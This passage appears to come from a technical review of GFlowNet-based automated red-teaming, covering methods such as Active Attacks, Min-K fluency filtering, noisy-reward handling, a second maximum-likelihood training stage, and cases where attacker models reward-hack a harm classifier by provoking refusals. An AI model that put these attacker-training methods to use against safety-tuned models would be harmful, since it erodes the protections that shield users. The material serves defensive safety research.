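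Every asynchronous GPT-2 attacker wrote clearly less varied prompts than the original, although Bartoldson and colleagues list improved diversity among the system's advantages. The Llama attackers wrote slightly more varied prompts and succeeded slightly less often. The asynchronous runs used a harm temperature of 0.05, half of Lee and colleagues' default, which makes the target distribution more peaked. This, rather than the outdated prompts, may explain the loss of variety with GPT-2. The two Llama runs also differ in more than buffer size, because the run with the larger buffer took fewer recent prompts.

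In the GPT-2 runs, adding searchers raised both success and variety, though going from 4 to 64 processors used 27 times as many GPU-hours. All searchers run the same attacker, so adding more produces more draws from the same distribution. This makes a kind of attack that appears once in ten million prompts easier to find, but only in proportion to the number of draws. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest giving each searcher a different region to explore, but leave this to future work.

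Experiments on other tasks tested how far training can rely on old samples. For a model that summarizes online posts, a separate reward model preferred its summaries 67% of the time when 40% of the training samples came from the latest transfer, 82% when the share was 50%, and 80% when it was 60%. Mathematical problems needed an even larger share of recent answers. The loss has the same exact solution wherever the samples come from, but a run of a few thousand steps doesn't reach it, and errors on outputs the model no longer produces use up part of each update. An attacker model may tolerate old prompts better or worse than these models did.

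### Why a proportional attacker stops exploring

None of these methods changes the rewards. Yun and colleagues argue that this is why GFlowNet attackers still settle on a few easy kinds of attack. Their printed examples from a plain GFlowNet attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct vary in wording, but all fall into the same hazard category, privacy.

This happens partly because the target distribution itself favours large families of easy attacks. If prompts of an easy kind have a total reward 1,000 times that of a hard kind, even a perfectly trained attacker writes the hard kind about once for every thousand of the easy kind. Replay can preserve a hard kind that the attacker has found, but only if those prompts stay in a buffer full of easy ones. The gaps for the easy prompts have also become small, so the loss does little to move the attacker towards other kinds.

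*Active Attacks* changes this by training the target to resist the prompts the attacker has already found. Suppose both kinds of prompt have harm scores of 0.95, and safety tuning lowers the easy kind's score to 0.01. Under Yun and colleagues' reward, exp(h/β) with β at 0.1, the easy kind's total reward falls by a factor of about 12,000. The hard kind, which had a thousandth of the easy kind's total reward, now has about twelve times as much as the easy kind.

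### Retraining the target

Yun and colleagues train for 5,000 steps and pause every 1,000 steps to tune the target, which makes four pauses and five successive attackers. During each round, they add every prompt whose harm score passes a threshold to a permanent collection. At the end of the round, they apply the usual safety tuning to the target, using its own refusals to the collected prompts.

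The method then resets the attacker to its state before reinforcement learning, because an attacker that had specialized in the old weaknesses might keep targeting them. It also empties the replay buffer, whose scores describe the previous version of the target. Otherwise, a prompt stored with a score of 0.95 would keep training the new attacker towards an attack that no longer works. The method keeps the collection, and after the last round the final attacker learns from all of it. The published algorithm doesn't include a step for resetting the learned estimate of log Z, although the sum of the rewards changes whenever the target does.

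The final safety tuning also uses the prompts from all rounds together. A target updated round by round might reflect the latest prompts more than the first ones, and combining the rounds avoids that bias.

Tuning the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes (5.76%) to the 22 hours and 34 minutes of GFlowNet training and needed about a third of the GPU memory. All the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had the same number of reward queries, so each of the five attackers had only a fifth of the usual budget.

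However, *Active Attacks* has to change the target's weights, whereas earlier attackers need only its text output. A developer testing its own model can do this, but an outside tester might have to use a small open model as a substitute.

### The cross-attack results

To compare two attackers, Yun and colleagues safety-tune one copy of a target on 1,024 prompts from the first attacker and another copy on 1,024 prompts from the second. Each attacker then attacks the copy tuned on the other's prompts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target, *Active Attacks* succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy tuned on plain GFlowNet prompts, while the plain GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy tuned on *Active Attacks* prompts.

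In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yun and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a relative gain of more than 400 times. The two figures come from different attackers against different copies of the target, not from a single test as the wording suggests. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. The same calculation gives about 40 on Gemma-3-4b-it and is undefined on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the plain GFlowNet never succeeded.

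Testing both attackers against the same copy gives a fairer comparison. The table gives their success rates, calculated from the published defence rates and averaged over four targets with three runs each.

| Prompts used to safety-tune the target | Plain GFlowNet | GFlowNet with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 39.2% | 48.5% |
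| Plain GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The REINFORCE and PPO rows are the most informative because neither GFlowNet attacker supplied the tuning prompts. *Active Attacks* leads by about 18 percentage points in the REINFORCE row and 9 in the PPO row, but not on every target. On the copy of Gemma-3-4b-it tuned with PPO prompts, the plain GFlowNet succeeded 57% of the time and *Active Attacks* 39%.

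The plain GFlowNet also has a higher success rate than *Active Attacks* against the original, untuned targets. The lower rate for *Active Attacks* is a reasonable tradeoff for broader coverage, since an attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one reliable request. In the fourth row, however, training the target to refuse the plain GFlowNet's prompts gives it little protection against *Active Attacks*, which still succeeds in more than a quarter of its attempts.

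Results vary widely between runs. The 31.28% on Qwen has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points, and the equivalent 26.2% on Gemma has one of 37 points. The gap appears on all four targets, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. In the reverse test, the plain GFlowNet never averaged more than 0.65% against a copy tuned on *Active Attacks* prompts.

The prompts also helped protect other models. Yun and colleagues collected them from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used them to tune nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The tuned models resisted between 97.5% and 99.4% of the test attacks. Models tuned on plain GFlowNet prompts, which worked slightly better on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, resisted between 62% and 99.7%. One of the six sets of test attacks came from *Active Attacks* itself, which favours the models tuned on its prompts, but an advantage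 in one set out of six can't account for a rise from 70.5% to 99.3% on the 70-billion-parameter model. A small open target may therefore be an adequate substitute when a tester can't retrain the model of interest.

Yun and colleagues also measure variety with categorical distance. The classifier puts each prompt into one of eleven hazard categories or a twelfth for harmless prompts, and categorical distance is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. It is low for an attacker that keeps rewording one topic, a repetition that embedding distance can miss. But because harmless prompts count as a category, an attacker with half of its prompts in one hazard category and half judged harmless would score about 0.5. The measure is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate. By this measure, *Active Attacks* was more varied than the other trained attackers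 while keeping a high success rate, and its variety rose with each round before levelling off after five.

In a supporting experiment with a different harm classifier, *Active Attacks* reached a success rate of 87.35% (standard deviation 0.15), compared with 82.03% for a plain GFlowNet. The paper gives the same 87.35% and 0.15 for an attacker in another comparison, where the variety is quite different, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

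*Active Attacks* also made REINFORCE and PPO attackers harder to defend against, so its benefit doesn't depend on sampling in proportion to reward. Much of the benefit may come from changing the target or from restarting the attacker, and the published comparisons don't separate these two effects. Running five fresh attackers against an unchanged target and pooling their prompts would separate them, because any advantage *Active Attacks* still had would have to come from retraining the target.

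### The distribution of the collected prompts

Each round of *Active Attacks* has its own target, and therefore its own rewards and normalizing constant. A perfect attacker would sample in proportion to reward within a round, but the prompts pooled across rounds would not follow any single round's reward distribution.

Suppose three kinds of attack start with total rewards of 90, 9 and 1, and each retraining eliminates the most common kind without affecting the others. If each round contributes the same number of prompts, a perfect attacker's prompts would be distributed as follows.

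| Round | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pooled | 30% | 33% | 37% |

The pooled collection is almost even, although the original rewards differ by a factor of 90. One could always define a reward afterwards that matches these percentages, but nobody chose that reward, and it would change with the number and length of the rounds. In practice the collection is further from any exact distribution, because it includes prompts from attackers that were still learning and keeps only those above the harm threshold.

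The even mixture helps with safety tuning because the developer wants enough examples of every weakness. It is less useful for estimating which weaknesses matter most in the original target. In this example, the third kind makes up 37% of the collection but has only 1% of the original reward. Some later prompts may not work on the original target at all, if they exploit weaknesses that the retraining introduced. That would fit the lower success rate of *Active Attacks* against untuned targets. A developer could find such prompts by scoring the collection again on the original model, but the number of prompts of each kind would still depend on when the target was retrained.

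## Noisy scores, gibberish and misled classifiers

A GFlowNet attacker learns the faults in its reward along with the rest of it. The same prompt gets different scores at different times, gibberish can earn moderate scores, and the harm classifier can misjudge a readable exchange. Scoring more responses per prompt reduces the random variation, but it doesn't correct the scores given to gibberish or a classifier's consistent errors.

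### Random scores

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so most of the randomness comes from the target, which answers a prompt differently each time. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, worked out what a GFlowNet learns from a random reward. Given enough capacity and training, it samples each object in proportion to exp(E[log R(x)]), where E is the average over the randomness. The reason lies in the squared loss. With a for log Z + log p(x) and L for the noisy log reward,

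E[(a − L)²] = (a − E[L])² + Var(L)

The attacker can't change the variance of L, so training can reduce only the other term, which is zero when a equals the average log reward.

This suits the reward of Lee and colleagues, which they define using the average log harm score. The mean of five log scores is an unbiased estimate of that average, so the updates on newly scored prompts point in the right direction on average, but they are very noisy. If a prompt's responses score 0.99 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, the log scores differ by 4.6, or by 46 after dividing by a harm temperature of 0.1. The mean of five then has a standard deviation of about 10, and an error of 10 in the log reward corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in the prompt's probability.

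Kwon and colleagues define the reward as the mean harm score and then take its logarithm. When the mean is estimated from a few responses, its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The table shows the reward an attacker would effectively learn.

| Scores of the responses | True average | Learned from 5 responses | Learned from 1 response |
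|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 half of the time, otherwise 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 one time in ten, otherwise 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Reliable prompts lose none of their reward, while a prompt that works one time in ten loses about two-thirds of its reward even with five responses. The normalizing constant would cancel this loss only if every prompt lost the same fraction. Kwon and colleagues score five responses per prompt in their evaluation but don't list a number in their training settings. With one response, the attacker would learn the geometric mean of the scores, as it does from Lee and colleagues' reward at β = 1.

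Lee and colleagues' reward penalizes unreliable prompts by definition. How strongly the other reward penalizes them depends on how many responses the developer can generate.

Zhang and colleagues propose learning the distribution of the flow through each pipe instead of a single value, which lets the user choose how strongly to avoid objects with uncertain rewards. Their method compares flows at every step, and Kwon and colleagues consider this kind of training too computationally demanding for language models.

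### Ignoring pairs with similar rewards

Kwon and colleagues' contrastive loss compares prompts in pairs, which doesn't amplify the noise in the scores overall. They worry that each comparison combines the noise of two scores, and for a single pair the variance of the noise does double. However, averaging over all pairs in a batch amounts to comparing each prompt with the batch mean. In a batch of 12, the noise in that comparison has 11/12 of the variance of the noise in one log reward.

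Their remedy, noisy gradient pruning, keeps a pair only if

|log R(x₁) − log R(x₂)| > σ

and ignores it otherwise. At σ = 0.5, the setting they list, one reward must be at least 1.65 times the other.

If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rule drops the comparison between the first two, but each still forms a pair with the third. From those pairs, the attacker learns to write the first prompt 3 times as often as the third and the second 2.67 times as often, so the ratio between the first two is the correct 9 to 8. Without the third prompt, no pair would remain, and the attacker could write only the first prompt without any loss.

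The general proof works the same way. Zero loss means that the two prompts in every remaining pair have the same value of log p(x) − log R(x). If chains of remaining pairs connect all the prompts, this value is the same for every prompt, so the optimum is the same as without pruning. The proof treats each reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't cover the random scores that motivated the rule.

Kwon and colleagues argue that such chains will exist by analogy with random graphs, in which 2,500 prompts would very probably connect if about 0.3% of pairs survived. A simpler test is whether the log rewards span more than 2σ. If they do, every prompt's log reward is more than σ away from either the highest or the lowest, and the prompts at those two extremes also form a surviving pair, so all the prompts connect. At σ = 0.5, the best prompt only needs to earn about 2.7 times the reward of the worst.

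This test predicts the results of their experiment on a 16 by 16 grid with four reward peaks and random noise in the rewards. Without the noise, the log rewards span about 5.7, so the cells should stay connected up to a σ of about 2.8. In the experiment, the cells were fully connected at σ values of 0, 1 and 2, and the model learned the distribution well. At 3, they were connected for about 60% of training, and the model took longer to reach a similar result. Above 3, they were never connected, and training failed to converge.

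In red-teaming, σ values from 0.1 to 0.5 worked best. Even at σ = 1, the rule removed no more than 30% of comparisons and every batch stayed connected. At σ = 7, the success rate stayed about the same but the number of unique attacks fell sharply. At that setting, the rule keeps a comparison only if one reward is more than 1,000 times the other. The attacker can learn from such comparisons to avoid complete failures, but they contain almost no information about how often it should write one successful attack relative to another.

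At sensible settings, pruning helps modestly. Adding it to the contrastive loss raised unique attacks from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%. The gain in unique attacks is about one standard deviation between runs in the main experiment. The gain in success rate looks larger, but the version that subtracts the batch mean reached 91.4% without pruning. Kwon and colleagues report that values of σ below 1 perform much like no pruning.

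A likely reason is that the rule uses the measured difference, which already includes the noise. If the prompt that scores 0.99 half of the time and 0.01 otherwise is scored twice, with five responses each time, the two log rewards differ by more than 0.5 in about 45% of cases. Pruning therefore often keeps the pair even though the true rewards are identical. It removes small differences between reliable prompts, but the worst noise comes from targets that sometimes comply and sometimes refuse.

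### Why gibberish wins

According to Kwon and colleagues, a classifier may give meaningless text a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3, apparently at random. They describe attackers that produce such text as stuck in local minima. The problem is worse for a GFlowNet, because even one trained to its exact optimum would produce almost entirely gibberish.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. If fluent text allows about 13 plausible choices at each step, only about 10²² of them are fluent. Even if every fluent string were a perfect attack and all the others scored 0.25, the others would have about 10⁷¹ times as much total reward. A harm temperature of 0.1 would reduce that ratio only to about 10⁶⁵. An exact proportional sampler would therefore almost never write a readable sentence, whereas an attacker that maximizes reward would choose a perfect score over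 0.25 if it ever found one.

Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability solves the counting problem, because the weights of all strings then sum to one before the harm score is applied. Kwon and colleagues find this too restrictive and prefer to exclude gibberish and treat all remaining text equally.

The simplest such rule sets a minimum for the prompt's total log-probability, for example −150. Because each added token lowers the total, this rule can accept short gibberish and reject longer fluent prompts. If the model gave every token in the vocabulary of 50,000 equal probability, each would have a log-probability of about −10.8, so ten tokens drawn uniformly would pass with a total of about −108. A fluent prompt of sixty tokens at −2.6 each would fail because its total is −156.

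### The Min-K rule

Kwon and colleagues therefore look only at the least likely tokens. They borrow the statistic from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which uses it to guess whether a model saw a text during training. The hypothesis there is that unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable. The original version averages over a fixed percentage of the tokens, while the red-teaming version uses a fixed number k:

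M_k(x) = (1/k) · Σ log p_ref(token | preceding text), summed over the k least likely tokens

If M_k(x) is below a threshold T, the prompt gets a log reward of −300. Otherwise its reward is the harm score alone, and the reference model has no further influence.

The published setting is k = 7, and a threshold around −10 balanced success and variety best. Suppose a prompt contains an unusual name with a log-probability of −18, and its next six least likely tokens have −6 each. The average of these seven is about −7.7, which is above the threshold, so the prompt passes. With k = 1, the name alone would disqualify it. A string with seven tokens at −14 fails with either value of k. The number of unique attacks increased with k and levelled off at about k = 6. With k = 1, the prompts resembled those produced when the reward was multiplied by the reference probability. With k = 7, they were longer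 and included rarer words.

The threshold matters more. At −20 or below, the attacker found no successful prompts. Kwon and colleagues explain that training then behaves as if there were no constraint, which fits their rule because it penalizes fewer prompts as the threshold falls. They also say that most attacks receive the penalty, which is inconsistent with that rule.

They also describe the statistic as robust to length, which is only partly true. A longer prompt has more chances to include seven unlikely tokens, so its average tends to be lower even if it is equally fluent. The original percentage would largely avoid this, but would tolerate more unlikely words in a long prompt.

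Whether the −300 penalty is large enough also depends on prompt length. By the same count of strings, gibberish would outweigh fluent text again once prompts exceeded about 36 tokens. This hardly matters in practice, because the attacker starts out writing fluent text and the penalty pushes it back whenever it strays. But it means that the starting point and short duration of training, along with the target distribution, help explain why the output is fluent.

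### How much of the gain comes from the reward

Kwon and colleagues trained attackers on four versions of the reward. For each version, they trained some with a learned normalizing constant and others with the contrastive loss. The table gives the number of unique attacks among 1,024 prompts.

| Reward | Learned Z | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Harm score × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
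| Harm score, with a minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Harm score, with the Min-K rule | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the multiplication with either cutoff raised the number of unique attacks almost fivefold under the original loss, while changing the loss under the original reward added only six. The complete method in this ablation, which also includes pruning, found 121 unique attacks, 107 more than the original loss and reward. The Min-K rule accounts for 53 of the additional attacks if it is added before the contrastive loss and 88 if it is added after, so between half and four-fifths of the gain comes from the reward. The paper's title and its name for the method emphasize the loss instead.

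The evidence for Min-K over a plain cutoff is stronger with the contrastive loss than with the learned Z. With the learned Z, the two methods differ by two attacks, much less than the usual variation between runs. The difference is 30 attacks with the contrastive loss, which is harder to attribute to chance. Kwon and colleagues also found the plain cutoff more sensitive to its threshold.

They write the multiplied reward without temperatures, so the ablation may have given harm less weight than Lee and colleagues do at β = 0.1. This probably isn't the main reason for the low numbers, because the GFlowNet baseline in the main experiment uses Lee and colleagues' own implementation and found about 18 unique attacks, close to the 14 in the ablation. That baseline also lacks the Min-K rule, so the headline comparison of 134 unique attacks with 18 combines the effects of a better reward and a better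 loss.

### A classifier that rewarded refusals

Fluent prompts can also earn undeserved rewards. Lee and colleagues showed this by swapping Llama Guard, a classifier built to judge conversations with language models, for a hate-speech classifier based on the smaller model RoBERTa. They trained their attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and scored the results with both classifiers.

The target refused in all four examples in the paper. The hate-speech classifier still scored the exchanges from 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them 0.02 or less. The attacker had learned to provoke refusals that sound harmful. These refusals mostly restate the request, so the hate-speech classifier may have reacted to the hostile words without accounting for the target's rejection of them.

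This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Lee and colleagues also saw it with REINFORCE and the curiosity-driven PPO attacker, against both Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2b-it. They used Llama Guard for the safety-tuned targets and kept the hate-speech classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which lack such tuning. A classifier can thus work well enough on targets that seldom refuse but fail on a safer model, because it has to score refusals, which rarely came up before.

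Hong and colleagues had checked for this problem earlier. They trained attackers with a RoBERTa classifier and compared its scores on the targets' responses with those of two other toxicity classifiers. The scores correlated strongly, so Hong and colleagues concluded that the attackers had not overfitted to the RoBERTa classifier.

However, a classifier can make many errors even when its scores correlate highly with another's. Suppose two classifiers agree that 450 of 1,000 responses are harmful and 450 are harmless, but only the training classifier calls the other 100 harmful. The correlation is 0.82, yet the second classifier rejects 18% of the responses that the training classifier counts as successes. An attacker that discovered prompts that produce those 100 responses could then write mostly similar prompts. The correlation also can't reveal errors that all the classifiers share.

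### Scoring the same attacks with ShieldGemma

Kwon and colleagues tested this more directly by training with Llama Guard 3 and scoring the finished attacks with ShieldGemma-9B, a classifier from a different developer. The comparison includes Rainbow Teaming, which rewrites prompts to fill a grid of predefined styles and topics, and Jailbreak-R1, a ready-made attacker with 8 billion parameters.

| Attacker | Success, Llama Guard | Success, ShieldGemma | Unique attacks, Llama Guard | Unique attacks, ShieldGemma |
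|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 91.4% | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 93.6% | 134.0 | 107.1 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 75.3 | 23.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 2.3% | 33.0 | 19.5 |

Both GFlowNet attackers kept their high success rates, which is good evidence that they weren't exploiting a peculiarity of Llama Guard. But Stable-GFlowNet lost a fifth of its unique attacks. These are counted by cluster, and a cluster with one successful prompt counts as much as one with a hundred, so the lost clusters were probably small. If so, the classifiers agree on the common kinds of attack and disagree more often on the rare ones, which contribute most to the count of unique attacks.

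The collapse of Rainbow Teaming is probably not real. Another table in the same paper lists 38 successes among the method's 1,024 prompts under Llama Guard, which is 3.7%, not 66.1%. The ShieldGemma counts also need some caution. Kwon and colleagues present them as means of three trials, but one count is 107.14, which can't be the mean of three whole numbers.

Yun and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 2 with HarmAug-Guard as the classifier used during training. Such a change shows that a method can work with more than one reward, but detecting exploitation requires using the second classifier to score prompts from an attacker trained without it.

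Classifiers can agree that an attack succeeded without showing how serious it is. Several of the successful attacks that Kwon and colleagues print are requests for humorous slogans or names for scams, with harm scores from 0.57 to 0.89. A developer might reasonably give these lower priority than practical help with committing fraud, but a reward based only on the score may rank the two similarly.

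Classifiers also mislabel the type of harm, which affects measures of variety based on hazard categories. For example, Yun and colleagues list a request to insult a tourist under sex-related crimes. Kwon and colleagues found no attacks in that category and report that the classifier mostly labels prompts that belong there as violent crime.

### Matching a wrong reward

An attacker that matches its target distribution perfectly samples misclassified prompts in proportion to their reward. Suppose there are 500 equally natural prompts. Of these, 100 work and have a harm score of 0.95, and the target refuses the other 400 but the classifier scores them at 0.90. At β = 0.1, the refused prompts make up 70% of an exact sampler's output. An attacker that purely maximized reward would write only prompts that work.

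If the refused prompts scored 0.96 instead, the maximizing attacker would write only those, while 18% of the proportional sampler's prompts would still work. Proportional sampling thus protects against an error at the top of the scale, but it also produces overrated prompts with lower scores, which a maximizer would ignore. As with gibberish, many moderately overrated prompts can together be sampled more often than a few good ones.

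Each of these false successes raises the measured success rate, and one unlike the others also raises the count of unique attacks. In safety tuning, such prompts take up places in the training set but only teach refusals the target already gives. Retraining the target between rounds, as Yun and colleagues do, wouldn't remove them. If the classifier gives a refusal a high score, teaching the target to refuse leaves the score high, so the next attacker is still rewarded for writing the prompt.

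Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles noisy rewards but can't correct a biased classifier. Lee and colleagues add that harm often depends on who is using the model and where. A second classifier, or a person reading a sample of the transcripts, can catch false successes after training. Failures that the training classifier misses are harder to find. Their rewards are close to zero, so a well-trained attacker rarely writes the prompts that cause them, and a second classifier gets few or none to score.

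## The second training stage on collected prompts

Lee and colleagues use GFlowNet training to find prompts. They then discard the trained attacker and train a fresh copy of the original attacker on the best of those prompts. This second attacker produces their best results.

During the first stage, the training code permanently saves each new prompt whose harm score over the target's five responses is at least 0.7 and whose log-probability under the reference model is at least −100. The second stage resets the attacker to its state before GFlowNet training, then trains it on the saved prompts by maximum likelihood, the ordinary way to train a language model on text. Each update raises the average log-probability of a batch of these prompts. Lee and colleagues compare this to behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to imitate recorded expert behaviour.

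The published algorithm applies the harm threshold to the average log score, so a prompt needs a geometric mean score of 0.7. Four responses at 0.99 and one at 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.40, so one clear refusal is enough to exclude a prompt. Unreliable prompts can still pass the threshold by luck. A prompt that works half the time has a 3% chance of five successes in a row, and it gets another chance whenever the attacker generates it again.

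The naturalness threshold is looser, and the three example prompts, with log-probabilities of −26, −83 and −88, would all pass. But the threshold applies to the whole prompt, so it still excludes long ones. The prompt at −83 averages about −4.9 per word, and at that rate the limit is about 20 words.

### Why the temperatures matter less

Suppose two equally natural prompts have harm scores of 0.99 and 0.71. The GFlowNet target distribution gives the first prompt 28 times the weight of the second at β = 0.1, and about 270 trillion times at β = 0.01. The second stage counts each prompt once. It also ignores differences in naturalness. At γ = 1, the prompt with a naturalness of −26 has more than 10²⁴ times the reward of the equally harmful one at −83, but the second stage treats them alike.

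Neither threshold depends on β or γ. These temperatures still affect which prompts the first stage finds, and a bad choice could leave very few to collect, but they no longer determine how much weight each collected prompt gets. This is probably why the attackers in the β sweep stayed effective and diverse after the second stage.

The developer must now choose two thresholds instead, but these are easier to adjust. Because the scores of all prompts are saved, changing a threshold requires repeating only the short second stage, rather than the whole GFlowNet run as changing β does.

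The second stage also penalizes different mistakes. Maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL divergence from the collection to the attacker, which heavily penalizes an attacker that misses a whole kind of attack. Reverse KL barely penalizes this. If the collection splits evenly between two kinds of attack, and the attacker writes one of them with a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, the forward divergence is about 34 and the reverse is 0.69. Forward KL can be used here because the first stage has already supplied samples from the distribution to be learned.

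### What the final attacker samples

The final attacker therefore doesn't sample in proportion to reward. If it fitted a collection of N different prompts perfectly, it would write only those prompts, each with probability 1/N. In practice it also writes prompts that resemble the collected ones. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a smooth approximation to the distribution over the high-reward prompts found during training.

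The final attacker writes each kind of attack roughly in proportion to the number of acceptable prompts of that kind collected in the first stage. If the collection holds 8,000 wordings of one request and 1,000 of another, the attacker will write the first about eight times as often, even if the second is more harmful, so near-copies remain a problem. It is unclear from the published algorithm whether a prompt that the attacker writes repeatedly enters the collection once or many times. If repeats count, the concentration is worse.

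However, the collection covers the whole run, so it still includes kinds of attack that the attacker wrote early in training and later abandoned. Even a GFlowNet attacker that has collapsed by the end of its run can leave a varied collection. But this means the first stage serves as a search procedure, and proofs about its exact optimum have little bearing on the attacker that the developer finally uses.

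It's unclear how much the final attacker generalizes. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage takes 1,000 steps with batches of 2,048 prompts from a collection of 9,021, so it uses each prompt about 227 times. That may be enough for GPT-2 to memorize many of them. But an attacker that only reproduced the collection should succeed almost every time, and this one succeeded 62.7% of the time. Either much of its output is new, or many of the collected prompts had passed by luck. Counting exact copies in the output would help settle this.

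### Success rates and cost

On Gemma-2b-it, the second stage raised the attacker's average success rate over five runs from 11.57% to 85.16%, with standard deviations of about one percentage point.

The second stage also takes little compute. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, it added 1 hour and 58 minutes to the nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training and needed about half as much GPU memory. It generates no new prompts or responses and runs no classifier.

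These results don't show how much of the improvement on Gemma-2b-it depends on GFlowNet training. Lee and colleagues give the initial attacker's success rate as 3.94% in one table and 14.99% in another. If the second figure is right, GFlowNet training made the attacker less successful.

Filtering alone might raise the success rate substantially, even from 3.94%. If a developer skipped GFlowNet training and drew 320,000 prompts from the initial attacker, about as many as the first stage generates, around 12,600 would succeed against Gemma-2b-it. Fewer would pass the stricter threshold of 0.7, but there might still be enough to train on. Running the second stage on them would show how much of the 85.16% success rate comes from filtering and retraining.

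The first stage is much easier to justify on Llama-2-7b-chat, where the initial attacker succeeds only 0.17% of the time. The same 320,000 draws from that attacker would produce about 540 successes, while GFlowNet training produced more than 16 times as many usable prompts.

### Collecting prompts with PPO instead

To test this stage, Lee and colleagues planned to train on prompts from PPO instead of the GFlowNet, but the PPO run against Llama-2-7b-chat produced no usable prompts. They conclude that a diversity-seeking method such as a GFlowNet is crucial for collecting effective prompts.

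The experiment is good evidence that this GFlowNet run explored better than this PPO run. The PPO attacker's prompts were more varied, with an average cosine distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the attacker trained on the GFlowNet collection. But they didn't work, and the PPO attacker apparently did worse than the initial attacker, which should find a few hundred successes by chance in the same number of draws. The PPO collection was empty, perhaps because the novelty bonuses outweighed the harm score. Different weights for those bonuses might have produced some prompts to collect.

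Because the PPO collection was empty, the experiment also can't show whether the second stage works better on GFlowNet prompts than on PPO prompts. Testing that would require a target on which both methods succeed, such as GPT-2 or Dolly-v2-7b, for which Lee and colleagues report that PPO found effective prompts. One could then train on equally large collections from each method and compare the results. REINFORCE would be worth including too, because it may write many other successful prompts before it ends up repeating a single one.

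### Reusing the prompts on a new target

A developer who has attacked one target can adapt the attacker to another without repeating GFlowNet training. The new target responds to the stored prompts, and the classifier scores the responses. The naturalness scores stay the same because they come from the reference model. The developer then applies the two thresholds again and trains the initial attacker on the prompts that pass.

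Lee and colleagues used the prompts from their run against Gemma-2b-it to adapt the attacker to five other models, three Gemma and two Llama. Without adaptation, the attacker succeeded between 27% and 77% of the time on these models. They report that rescoring the prompts and retraining the attacker significantly improved these success rates.

How much this saves depends on which prompts the developer rescores. Rescoring all roughly 320,000 prompts with five responses each would take 1.6 million responses, as many as the first stage. The developer would still save the time needed to write the prompts and update the attacker, and could process the responses in larger batches. Rescoring only 10,000 prompts that had passed on the old target would take 50,000 responses, but it would miss any prompt that failed on the old target but works on the new one.

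Rescoring can reveal only weaknesses that at least one stored prompt exploits. GFlowNet training against Gemma-2b-it did not reward prompts for exploiting weaknesses found only in a Llama model, so the adapted attacker is likely to find mainly weaknesses that the two models share.

### Later attackers with and without this stage

Ozcam and colleagues use the full sequence of supervised fine-tuning, GFlowNet training and maximum likelihood. Their attacker succeeded 8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 79% after all three steps, and its prompts became less similar to one another. They give no result between the last two steps, so their experiment can't separate the effects of those steps.

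Yun and colleagues also finish with maximum likelihood training, both for their plain GFlowNet baseline and for their own method. Their published algorithm has a harm threshold but no naturalness threshold. They describe no such retraining for REINFORCE or PPO, so the GFlowNet attackers get an extra step in the comparison. Smoothing gives the collected prompts equal weight, but it can't add a kind of attack that the collection lacks. The plain GFlowNet attacker whose printed examples all concern privacy had already been through the second stage.

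The second stage isn't always needed for a high success rate. Bartoldson and colleagues omit it, though they note that it improves performance. In their comparison, a Llama attacker reached a 100% success rate against the safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the first stage alone. The poor first-stage result on Gemma-2b-it may therefore be partly due to the small GPT-2 attacker as well as the target's defences.

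Kwon and colleagues start from a supervised fine-tuned attacker and report results without the second stage. Their fluency cutoff already serves part of that stage's purpose by replacing a graded naturalness reward with a threshold. They report 134 unique attacks for their method and 18 for their GFlowNet baseline, which they describe only as trajectory balance with a replay buffer, so the baseline appears to be the first stage alone. A second stage could have made the baseline's attacks more varied by bringing back prompts from earlier in the run, but whether it would have closed much of the gap depends on how varied those prompts were.

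## Coverage and stability compared with PPO and other attackers

Comparisons between attackers depend on what counts as a different prompt. Lee and colleagues measure variety by mean cosine distance, while Kwon and colleagues mainly count unique attacks, so an attacker can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Measuring success and variety

Both teams call a prompt successful if its harm score is above 0.5, but Kwon and colleagues first average the score over five responses. This makes their test stricter for unreliable prompts. A prompt that works 20% of the time passes a single-response test at that rate, but passes the five-response test only about 6% of the time.

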